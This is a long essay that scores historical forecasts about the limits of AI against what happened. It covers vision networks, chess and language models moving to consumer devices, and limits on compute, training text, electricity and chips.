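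Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton recalled in 2015 that, by the late 1990s, most researchers thought it was impractical to train a network to find its own useful layers of visual features. Moravec had already listed neural nets among the "well publicized fads" of the 1980s that worked in demonstrations and then stalled on real problems. Yet LeCun's networks were reading handwritten amounts on bank cheques in the 1990s. They were *convolutional*, which means they applied the same small detectors all over the image and so had far fewer weights to learn.

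### ImageNet in 2012

Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues built ImageNet by gathering photographs from the web and paying online workers to label them. Its annual contest gave entrants 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses about each new photograph, and the organisers counted an error if none was right.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network with 60 million parameters in the ImageNet competition. Their error rate was 15.3%, and the next best team's was 26.2%. The margin of 10.9 percentage points was more than four times the improvement from the 2010 winner to the 2011 winner.

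Training the network took five to six days on two graphics cards, which had cost $499 each at launch. The cards could do at most 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in six days. A 1-MIPS computer might have needed 50,000 years for the same work, and one of the 500-MIPS machines that Moravec reported in 1998 might have needed about a century.

Running the trained network takes far less computation, about 1.4 billion operations per photograph. A 1-MIPS computer could do that in under half an hour, though the parameters would have filled the memory of about 200 PDP-10s. McCarthy was nearly right that a slow computer could run a good vision program, but this program consisted mostly of learned numbers that nobody could have found on a slow computer. Moravec's figures were also fairly accurate for running a program. At ten photographs a second, the network needs about 14,000 MIPS, close to the 10,000 he had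 suggested for finding objects in clutter.

The Toronto team also used better training techniques. Their *rectified* units output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive input unchanged. The slope for positive inputs is 1, so multiplying the slopes across many layers no longer shrinks the product. In one test, a small network with these units learned six times as fast as one with S-shaped units. The team also switched off random units during training, which discouraged the network from memorising the photographs.

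Computing power made up for some of the missing techniques. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland used ordinary backpropagation to train networks with several layers and S-shaped activation functions to read handwritten digits. The networks misread 0.35% of the digits, a record at the time. The researchers credited the networks' large size, many distorted copies of the training images, and graphics cards. But graphics cards would not have been enough to recognize photographs without a large labelled collection.

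The sceptics could have foreseen the growth in computing power, since Moravec had plotted it in 1976, but they could hardly have foreseen that video game sales would fund the chips. The labelled photographs were much harder to predict in 1969, because they depended on digital cameras, the web and online workers. By the late 1990s a sceptic could have expected large collections of images, but not cheap labels for them. Kunihiko Fukushima had already used the rectified unit in a visual network in 1969, the year *Perceptrons* was published, but its main advantage is in large networks that nobody could train at the time.

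### Machine vision since 2012

In 2015 Microsoft researchers added shortcuts that carry signals past some of a network's layers, so that gradients can travel back without shrinking. They trained a network with 152 layers and got 3.6% of the ImageNet photographs wrong. A researcher who had practised the task got about 5% wrong.

More computation also continued to replace careful design. A vision researcher quoted by New Savanna (2026) spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks, but in early 2021 a simple system trained with far more compute "obliterated" them. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) describes the same pattern across AI, although many researchers had expected progress to require a long series of breakthroughs.

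Programs now do many practical visual tasks well. In 2018 the best face-recognition program in US government tests failed in 0.2% of searches through 26.6 million photographs, down from 4% for the best program in 2014. In 2025 Meta released a model that outlines every example of an object the user names. That year, Waymo's driverless taxis were giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week, though they also use radar and laser scanners and so don't test vision alone.

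Some visual tasks that people find trivial have remained difficult for AI models. In 2024 Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked four leading language models that accept images to do simple tasks, such as counting how many times two lines crossed and saying whether two circles overlapped. The models averaged about 58%. On *BabyVision*, a test of basic visual puzzles published in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got about half right, while adults got 94%. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores indicate the kind of weakness more reliably than its current size.

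People can also fool vision systems deliberately by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that programs could classify a standard set of small pictures almost perfectly, but that their best model got only 74% right when the pictures were altered this way. They predicted that more training would slowly raise this to about 90%, and said that achieving a large improvement by scaling alone was impractical. This is a new argument from limits, and it assumes that training methods stay the same.

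### The four marks for vision

Moravec's forecasts are easy to score because they give an amount of computing power, a price and a date. The 1976 forecast had clearly failed by 1986, and anyone can check the later ones against computer prices. Minsky and Papert judged that more layers would be sterile, but they gave no date or amount of computing power at which they would have expected success. Someone who agreed with them could therefore dismiss each small success, and only a broad one like that of 2012 could settle the question.

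The timing marks for Moravec's 1988 and 1998 claims apply to his predictions about hardware. He expected machines to rival human intelligence later, and in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted this would happen by 2050. His reasons are marked "partly" because vision needed labelled images and better training as well as processing power.

| Claim | When and how the capability came | Limit real? | Blocked? | Timing right? | Reason right? |
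|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969, Minsky and Papert: one layer of weights cannot compute exclusive-or | Learned by 1986; a second layer, trained by backpropagation | Yes | Yes | No date given | Yes |
| 1969, Minsky and Papert: adding layers is probably sterile | Small problems in 1986, photographs in 2012; backpropagation, faster chips and labelled images | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| 1976, McCarthy: current ideas may not give human-level vision even with a billion times the power | Naming objects in photographs in the 2010s; trained networks | Yes | Yes | No date given | Partly |
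| 1976, Moravec: computers are a million times too weak, for about ten more years | As above | Yes | Yes | No, too early | Partly |
| 1988, Moravec: brain-scale computing for $10 million before 2010 and for $1,000 by 2030 | Hardware by 2004 and about 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 1991, Moravec: neural nets bog down on real problems | 2012; graphics chips, labelled images and better training | Yes | Yes | No date given | None given |
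| 1998, Moravec: ten times the 1988 figure, in home computers before 2030 | Hardware in 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Late 1990s, common view: networks cannot learn useful layers of visual features | 2012; graphics chips, labelled images and better training | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |

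## How long does a capability stay confined to large machines?

The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest ran on two graphics cards sold for video games. Many other capabilities first appeared on machines that only a large company could afford, but later spread to consumer devices. Championship-level chess took about twelve years to reach a phone, while a language model comparable to GPT-4 reached gaming computers in little more than a year. In most cases, better programs contributed more to this than better devices did.

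### Chess from Deep Blue to a phone

Shortly after Kasparov won the 1996 match, a journalist asked the Deep Blue team why he was so hard to beat. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Horgan quotes the team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, as saying "without the parallel processor we developed, you cannot do it." Murray Campbell added that playing close to the champion's level required searching 100 million positions a second.

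Personal computers were much slower than Deep Blue. *Kasparov v. Deep Blue revisited* (Middleton, 1998) reposted a *Byte* article that put a leading PC program at 15,000 to 20,000 positions a second. Deep Blue averaged at least 6,300 times that speed in the 1997 rematch.

PC programs were improving, though. At the Harvard Cup, where computers played grandmasters in fast games, the computers, mostly PC programs, took 25% of the points in 1991 and 35% in 1995 (Müller and Schaeffer, *Man Versus Machine*, 2018). Their programmers had no special chips, so they added chess knowledge and refined the rules for when to search deeper and when to stop. Even so, Campbell recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006) that the PC programs of 1997 were "trivial opponents" for Deep Blue.

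Hsu expected another special chip to close the gap. In 1999, while founding a company to build one, he wrote that the chip could let a desktop computer beat the world champion as early as 2000. But ordinary processors turned out to be enough. Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's title in 2000, prepared for a match planned for 2001 by checking the Deep Blue games with the commercial program Fritz on a laptop. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, he recalls that Fritz usually matched Deep Blue's moves when they depended on calculation, and slightly improved on them when they depended on judgement. This is one expert's recollection of six games. Campbell said more cautiously in his interview that he suspected the top commercial programs had caught up with Deep Blue by then.

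Matches at full tournament speed give a later date. Kramnik drew with Deep Fritz in 2002 and lost to it 4–2 in December 2006, according to FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006). Coding Horror's *Chess* reports that the computer had two ordinary Intel processors and examined about eight million positions a second. That was a sixteenth of Deep Blue's average. Kramnik overlooked a mate in one in the second game, so the score somewhat exaggerates the difference in strength.

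In August 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4 scored 9½ out of 10 at a tournament in Buenos Aires, running on a phone with a 528-megahertz processor. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) puts the program's performance rating at 2938, above Deep Blue's 2875 against Kasparov. But Pocket Fritz faced much weaker opponents. HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009* lists the second- and third-place players at 2406 and 2522. One loss in place of a win would also have lowered the program's performance rating by about 200 points.

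The phone examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about as many as a PC program did in 1997. If the phone was as strong as Deep Blue, better programming had made up for the entire difference in speed, by halving about once a year the number of positions a program needed to examine to play that well.

### Image networks and speech recognisers

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections on ten million unlabelled images. It learned to detect faces and cats. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total.

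About eighteen months later, Coates, Huval and colleagues trained networks of that size in a couple of days on three machines with graphics processors (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). Andrew Ng worked on both projects. The Register (2013) put the hardware cost at about $20,000, compared with $1 million for Google's. Coates and colleagues noted that earlier work at this scale had used thousands of processor cores, but the task had never required them. Graphics processors were already on sale in 2011, but researchers lacked a good way to spread one network across many of them.

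Speech recognition took longer to leave the data centre. When Apple launched Siri on the iPhone in 2011, the phone sent recordings to Apple's servers. Apple did not move most of the recognition onto the phone until 2021. A conventional recogniser combined separate models of sounds, pronunciations and word sequences, and the tables of word sequences took up a lot of memory. Google's researchers replaced these models with a single network that turned sound directly into text. *Streaming End-to-end Speech Recognition For Mobile Devices* (2018) describes a version that ran at twice the speed of speech on a Pixel phone and made over 20% fewer errors than an earlier recogniser built for phones.

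Shangguan, Li and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Optimizing Speech Recognition For The Edge* that most speech recognisers in use still ran on servers, but that a move to phones was under way. They made their own recogniser about ten times smaller by choosing more efficient layers, deleting unimportant connections and storing the remaining numbers less precisely. Six months later, Sainath, He and colleagues (2020) reported in *A Streaming On-Device End-to-End Model* a phone recogniser that was more than 400 times smaller than a conventional server system and had an 8% lower error rate at the same delay. Phones had caught up with the older kind of server system, although servers could also run larger versions of the new kind.

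### Memory bandwidth

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the processor normally has to read all the model's parameters, or weights, from memory. The time this takes sets a rough ceiling on the speed of the output:

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Suppose a phone can read 50 gigabytes a second from its memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Even if the model fitted in memory, the phone could produce only about 0.4 tokens a second (50 ÷ 140). A model with 3 billion parameters at half a byte each takes up 1.5 gigabytes, so the same phone could produce about 33 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

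A faster processor would not help much. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 140 billion for the larger model. A chip that does two trillion operations a second could do the arithmetic for 14 tokens a second, but it would spend nearly all its time waiting for the weights to be read from memory. Data centres reduce this problem by processing many users' requests together, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each user, but a phone usually has only one user. Memory matters enough that Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index comparing AI hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed.

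Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B has about 31 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. Stored at roughly half a byte per parameter, the whole model needs about 17 gigabytes of memory, but the processor reads only about 1.6 gigabytes per token. A laptop with enough memory and a memory bandwidth of 50 gigabytes a second could therefore run it at about 30 tokens a second.

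No program has removed the bandwidth limit. Language models reached personal computers mainly because developers reduced the number of bytes a model needs to reach a given quality.

### Quantization, distillation and better training

*Quantization* means storing each weight with fewer bits. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.7 and 0.7. A program can store each one in four bits as a whole number from −7 to 7, then multiply that number by 0.1 whenever it needs the weight. A weight of 0.234 becomes 2, and the program later reads it as 0.2. These rounding errors go in both directions, so they partly cancel when the network adds thousands of products.

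Using fewer bits per weight can reduce a model's accuracy very little. *WeNet* (2021), a paper on speech recognition software, reports that going from 32 bits to 8 raised the share of wrong characters in a Mandarin test from 5.58% to 5.59%. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes a language model almost four times smaller, usually with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy. Developers cannot repeat this saving for long, because going from four bits per weight to one would shrink the model by at most another factor of four.

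*Distillation* means training a small model to imitate a large one. Ordinary text shows only which word came next, whereas a large model gives a probability for every possible next word, so the small model can learn more from each example. Developers can also train the small model on solutions that the large one has written. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with a Qwen model of about 33 billion parameters. In data compiled by Epoch AI, the distilled model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 47% for Qwen's own version of the same size. The distilled model needed no more memory for its weights, but it took longer to answer because it wrote out long chains of reasoning.

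Developers can also train a small model on more text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, whose 13-billion-parameter version was trained on a trillion tokens and beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Within weeks the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran LLaMA models on a laptop. GPT-3's level of ability was then available on a laptop, about 33 months after GPT-3's release.

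GPT-4's level of capability stayed confined to large machines for about 15 months. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and in June 2024 Google released Gemma 2 27B, which can run on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. According to Epoch AI, Gemma scored 36% on GPQA Diamond and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31%. Gemma was also slightly ahead on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Gemma has 27 billion parameters, while Epoch lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed.

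### How long a gap takes to close

Suppose a task needs *G* times as much of some resource as a device has. Better methods halve the requirement every *h* months, and new devices double the supply every *d* months. After *t* months the remaining gap is

*G* ÷ 2^(*t*/*h* + *t*/*d*).

The gap closes when this equals 1, which gives

*t* = log₂(*G*) ÷ (1/*h* + 1/*d*).

If the gap is a factor of 100, the requirement halves every 8 months and device capacity doubles every 24, then the gap closes after *t* = 6.64 ÷ (1/8 + 1/24), or about 40 months. A forecaster who correctly predicted the hardware trend but treated the requirement as fixed would expect the gap to last 159 months, more than thirteen years.

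How fast requirements shrink is hard to estimate. From GPT-3 to LLaMA, the parameter count fell 13-fold in 33 months, or by half every nine months. From GPT-4 to Gemma 2, it fell 67-fold in 15 months, or by half every two and a half months. If device capacity keeps doubling every 24 months, a hundredfold gap would close in 43 months at the first rate and 15 months at the second.

Larger samples also point to fast rates. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's *capability density* as the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same performance, divided by the model's actual number. A 3-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. The paper's "densing law" is that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports that this rate came from a fit to 29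 open models. At that rate, a model with under 6 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter model from a year earlier. But the measurement depends on standard benchmarks, and *Densing Law of LLMs* acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability accurately.

Prices have fallen at a similar rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, halving every 3.6 to 5.2 months. This decline reflects better methods, better hardware and economic forces such as competition, so it doesn't measure shrinking requirements alone.

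### The lag behind the best models

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models of any size with the best that would run on a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090. It estimated the largest model that would fit by adding up the memory needed for the weights (0.54 bytes per parameter), the stored record of the conversation, and the supporting software. The estimate was about 27 billion parameters for a 24-gigabyte card and about 40 billion for the 32-gigabyte RTX 5090.

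The models that fitted on these cards were 6 to 12 months behind the best models. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but 12.4 months on LMArena, where people judge the answers. The small models were catching up on LMArena, gaining about 125 rating points a year compared with 80 for the leaders. Phones are further behind because they have much less memory than the cards and share it among all their apps.

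More recent figures cover open-weight models of any size, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, compared with about three months in an October 2025 estimate. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* says the measured lag probably understates the real gap when companies hold back their most capable models.

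A model that anyone can download may still be too big to run at home. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of seventeen RTX 5090 cards. The lag for a home computer is therefore longer than four months.

### What small models still lack

Small models remain worse at remembering facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Scores rose by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, or about 4.5 points with each doubling. If capability density had doubled every 3.5 months on this test too, models of a fixed size would have gained about 15 points a year. They gained 1.6 points a year, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Small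 models had become better at reasoning without storing facts any more efficiently. They can look facts up in a file or on the web, but only if the answer is written down where they can find it.

Long tasks are also difficult to run locally. At 33 tokens a second, a job that takes ten million tokens would last three and a half days. Longer reasoning also takes more memory to store. Epoch AI estimates that going from 8,000 tokens to 20,000 raises the memory required from under 7 gigabytes to about 15. That would cut the largest model an RTX 5090 can hold from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion.

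Benchmarks may make small models look better than they are. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, supports this for open models in general. They were 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months behind on eight with private questions. The two sets may also have tested different skills, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, which forecasts when home computers will match a leading model's benchmark scores, adds 6 to 12 months for matching it in real use.

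### The four marks for personal devices

The table's claims about GPT-3 and GPT-4 are conclusions anyone could have drawn from the models' size, not claims made by a particular person. The GPT-4 claim is rated "partly" for blocking because the delay was only about 15 months. Hsu's forecast is rated "partly" for timing because Kramnik's comparison suggests that a laptop was strong enough by about 2001, although no reigning world champion lost a match at full tournament speed to an ordinary computer until 2006.

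| Claim | When and how the capability came | Limit real? | Blocked? | Timing right? | Reason right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996, Tan: playing near the champion's level takes IBM's parallel processor | Ordinary computers by 2006, a phone in about 2009; better programs | Yes | Yes | No date given | No |
| 1999, Hsu: a special chip could let a desktop beat the champion as early as 2000 | 2006 at the latest; ordinary processors and better programs | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
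| Before 2013, common practice: networks with a billion connections need thousands of processor cores | 2013; three machines with graphics processors | Yes | No | No date given | No |
| 2019, Shangguan and colleagues: most speech recognisers run on servers, but smaller networks are moving them to phones | 2019 to 2021; smaller networks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2020: GPT-3's abilities need a data centre | Laptops in 2023; smaller models trained on more text, and quantization | Yes | Yes | No date given | No |
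| 2023: GPT-4's abilities need a data centre | Gaming computers in 2024; smaller, better-trained models | Yes | Partly | No date given | No |
| 2026, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*: small models cannot store as many facts as large ones | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

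## Did deep learning run out of compute, data, money or power when forecast to?

While some developers were fitting older capabilities into models small enough for phones, the leading companies kept making their newest models larger. One of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times the compute of the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, according to *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022). Growth that fast can't last long, so several groups of researchers calculated when it would end. Their forecasts are easier to check than most old claims about AI because they give amounts, prices and dates. But most of them predicted only the end of a trend, and AI can keep improving after that.

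### The price of 5% error

A group at MIT led by Neil Thompson estimated how much compute better image recognition would need. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, pointed out that large networks often have more parameters than training examples. One of the best image networks of the time had 480 million parameters for ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. This leads to a theoretical minimum for the cost of improvement:

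1. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples. If both grow together, compute grows as the square of the number of examples.
2. Statistical theory implies that error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes at least four times as many.
3. Halving the error therefore takes at least 4², or 16, times the compute.

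Actual progress had cost far more. In a 2022 revision, Thompson and colleagues compared 80 image networks and found that halving the error took about 5,000 times the compute, with a plausible range of 1,500 to 17,500. They counted an error whenever a network's first guess was wrong, which is stricter than the contest's rule of five guesses. By this measure the best network got 9% of the photographs wrong. When they estimated compute from the hardware each team had used, it rose with the 10.8th power of the improvement. Going from 9% to 5% would therefore multiply the compute by

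(9 ÷ 5)^10.8 ≈ 570.

That came to about 10²⁶ FLOP, at a cost of roughly $1 billion.

The estimated cost depended heavily on which curve was fitted to the data. An exponential curve fitted about as well, but it put the cost of reaching 5% error at $100 trillion. The estimate also changed quickly. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) had put the cost at $100 billion in IEEE Spectrum, with carbon emissions equal to a month of New York City's, and a year later the revised cost was a hundredth of that. By 2024 their co-author Gabriel Manso was using the New York comparison for an error of 3%, the Computing Community Consortium (2024) reported.

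The 2021 article noted that the best networks would reach 5% error on ImageNet by 2025 if recent gains continued. In 2025 the best published networks still got about 8% wrong on the official test. But ImageNet was a poor test of this forecast because about 6% of its test photographs have the wrong label, according to a 2021 estimate by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues. A network that recognised everything perfectly would therefore score about 6% error, and could reach 5% only by reproducing some of the labellers' mistakes.

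In 2022 Vijay Vasudevan and colleagues studied a relabelled part of the test, which accepts any correct answer when a photograph shows several things. The best networks already had an error rate below 3% on it. When the researchers checked the remaining mistakes by hand, they found that nearly half were correct answers. The relabelled test is easier than the original, but it is a better measure of whether a network can recognise objects.

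The compute also proved affordable. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is five times the amount the 2022 revision projected for reaching 5% error, though xAI used it to train a language model.

Thompson and colleagues never expected anyone to reach 5% by adding compute alone. They mainly concluded that progress would become unaffordable unless methods became much more efficient. They also found that three years of better algorithms were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, better algorithms alone would close a 570-fold gap in a little over eight years. If compute also grew fivefold a year, the gap would close in less than three.

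### How long anyone could pay for the trend

In 2018 researchers at OpenAI found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which means it grew 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calculated what it would cost to continue:

1. A petaFLOPS-day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, cost about $450 on Google's chips.
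2. By the end of 2021 the trend called for a training run of just over a million petaFLOPS-days, which would cost more than $450 million.
3. With the cost doubling every 3.4 months, a single run would cost as much as the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023. It would cost more than the entire US gross domestic product (GDP) by June 2026.

If the price of compute halved every two years, the last date would be only eleven months later. The supply of chips gave a similar deadline, since by the end of 2025 one training run would occupy every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Even if Lohn and Musser had undercounted the chips tenfold, that date would be only one year later, because the projected demand grew so fast.

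They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might have broken already, because GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted. They were right. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At the old rate, the largest run in mid-2025 would have used about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much as Grok 4 used.

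Lohn and Musser also wrote that AI progress "will not grind to a halt", and it has not. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes this as faster than the earlier trend. Measured capability was speeding up while compute was growing less than half as fast as in the 2010s.

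Their estimate for a future GPT-4 was also good. They assumed a model with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters and calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days. Epoch AI's estimate for the real GPT-4 is equivalent to about 230,000, although the model was probably a tenth of the size they assumed.

They were less accurate about what would replace the old trend. They expected developers to rely more on efficient algorithms and on specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and was trained for only a few weeks on 16 of Google's chips. Algorithms did improve, but companies also kept enlarging their general-purpose models. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later reported that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. But according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the cost of the most expensive training run has risen about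 tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. Compute growth of fivefold a year is slower than in the 2010s, but it still multiplies compute by about 3,000 in five years.

### Running out of text

Larger language models need more training text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) originally forecast that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text, such as books and news articles, before 2026. They expected lower-quality text to last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

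In 2024 they revised the forecast and stopped treating the two kinds of text separately. Researchers had found in the meantime that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than hand-picked collections, and that models still learned from text they had already seen. The new calculation compares supply with demand:

1. Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of text each. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. The median estimate is 510 trillion once the uncertainty in each figure is included.
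2. Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to use, but developers can train on it several times. The two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.
3. The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and their size was growing 2.4-fold a year.
4. At that rate they reach 400 trillion in about 4.2 years, or around 2028.

The likely range is 2026 to 2032. The date comes about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

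Demand for training data has grown roughly as forecast, at least among the developers who publish figures. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025, 2.4 times as many. Some of Qwen3's training text was synthetic (written by other models).

The 2024 forecast is still unresolved. The date given in the 2022 forecast passed without a slowdown, because models could learn from more than "high-quality text".

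Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to get around the data shortage. They thought synthetic data was one of the most promising ways, especially in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. They were less sure about ordinary language, where checking is harder and repeatedly training a model on its own output can make its writing more uniform and less realistic.

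Developers made rapid progress in just those checkable subjects. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Computation generates the new training material, so developers who run short of human text need more compute instead. Reinforcement learning also produced the reasoning models, which use extra compute on each question. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024. Todd reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

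### The "wall" claims

In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus published an article in *Nautilus* called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that the regular gains from larger models might stop, as Moore's law had begun to, and that these gains were measured by how well a network predicts the next word, not how well it understands. He expected larger models to remain unreliable about facts and reasoning. He recommended combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which work with explicit facts and rules.

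Marcus did not say when, or at what amount of compute, larger models would stop improving. If the title meant that progress was about to end, it was wrong within a year, when GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3 on most tests. His claim about reliability has held up longer. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on some of its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. Many AI systems now also use search engines, calculators and proof checkers, which is partly the combination Marcus recommended.

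The claims of late 2024 were about *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In November The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, partly because good text was scarce. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever then told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. At a conference in December, he said that pretraining "as we know it" would end because there is only one internet. He suggested that synthetic data, more compute at inference and agents might come next.

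Some headlines turned this into a claim that scaling was over, and OpenAI's next releases at first seemed to support it. Orion came out as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and disappointed many users. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst's view that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Each earlier version of GPT had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before, so on that trend GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but still produced a better model by relying more on reinforcement learning.

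Epoch AI expected training compute to return to its trend because companies had kept building data centres while their training runs stayed small. Todd concluded in October 2026 that pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and the software around agents were all still bringing gains. Sutskever was right that other methods would matter more, but the levelling-off in pretraining did not last.

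### Power and chips up to 2030

Epoch AI made a forecast in the opposite direction. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI asked whether anything would prevent training compute from growing fourfold a year for the rest of the decade. That rate leads to a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, ten thousand times GPT-4's. The study estimated the largest run that each of four resources would allow:

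| Resource | Largest possible run in 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electricity, for data centres spread across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Time for signals to pass through the network and between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible and that electricity would be the first resource to run short.

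The estimate of the run's power needs starts from Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. These needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times the compute, but chips would be four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic would double the efficiency again, and the run would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed 24-fold, so the run would need about 200 times as much as Meta's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together used about 20 gigawatts on average in 2024.

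Data centre construction was keeping up with this forecast by late 2026, when a single site could support a training run as large as the forecast implied. By Epoch AI's count, the largest data centre had the computing capacity of 80,000 H100 chips in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, and the figure for November 2026 is 1.5 million. Running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, 1.5 million H100s could complete a training run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Fourfold growth a year from GPT-4 would reach about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. However, the largest run with a published estimate is still Grok 4's.

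Electricity has not stopped the growth either. The study projected sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and one of Amazon's sites for Anthropic had reached about 1.1 gigawatts by 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the record would pass 5 gigawatts in about two years, which is also about how quickly companies can build a gigawatt site.

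The supply of chips is also on course, though its growth has slowed. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world's total at over 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. The study estimated that a single training run in 2030 might use 100 million. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of new chips was growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the world's total grows at that rate, it will reach nearly 600 million by the end of 2029, and the run would need about a sixth of it.

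### What it cost to keep going

Sceptics can reply that increased spending masked the limits. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That is about a ninety-fold increase in its annual rate of spending. US investment in computing infrastructure doubled to 1.4% of GDP by early 2026. In June, Epoch AI projected that five of the largest technology companies would soon invest more cash than their operations brought in.

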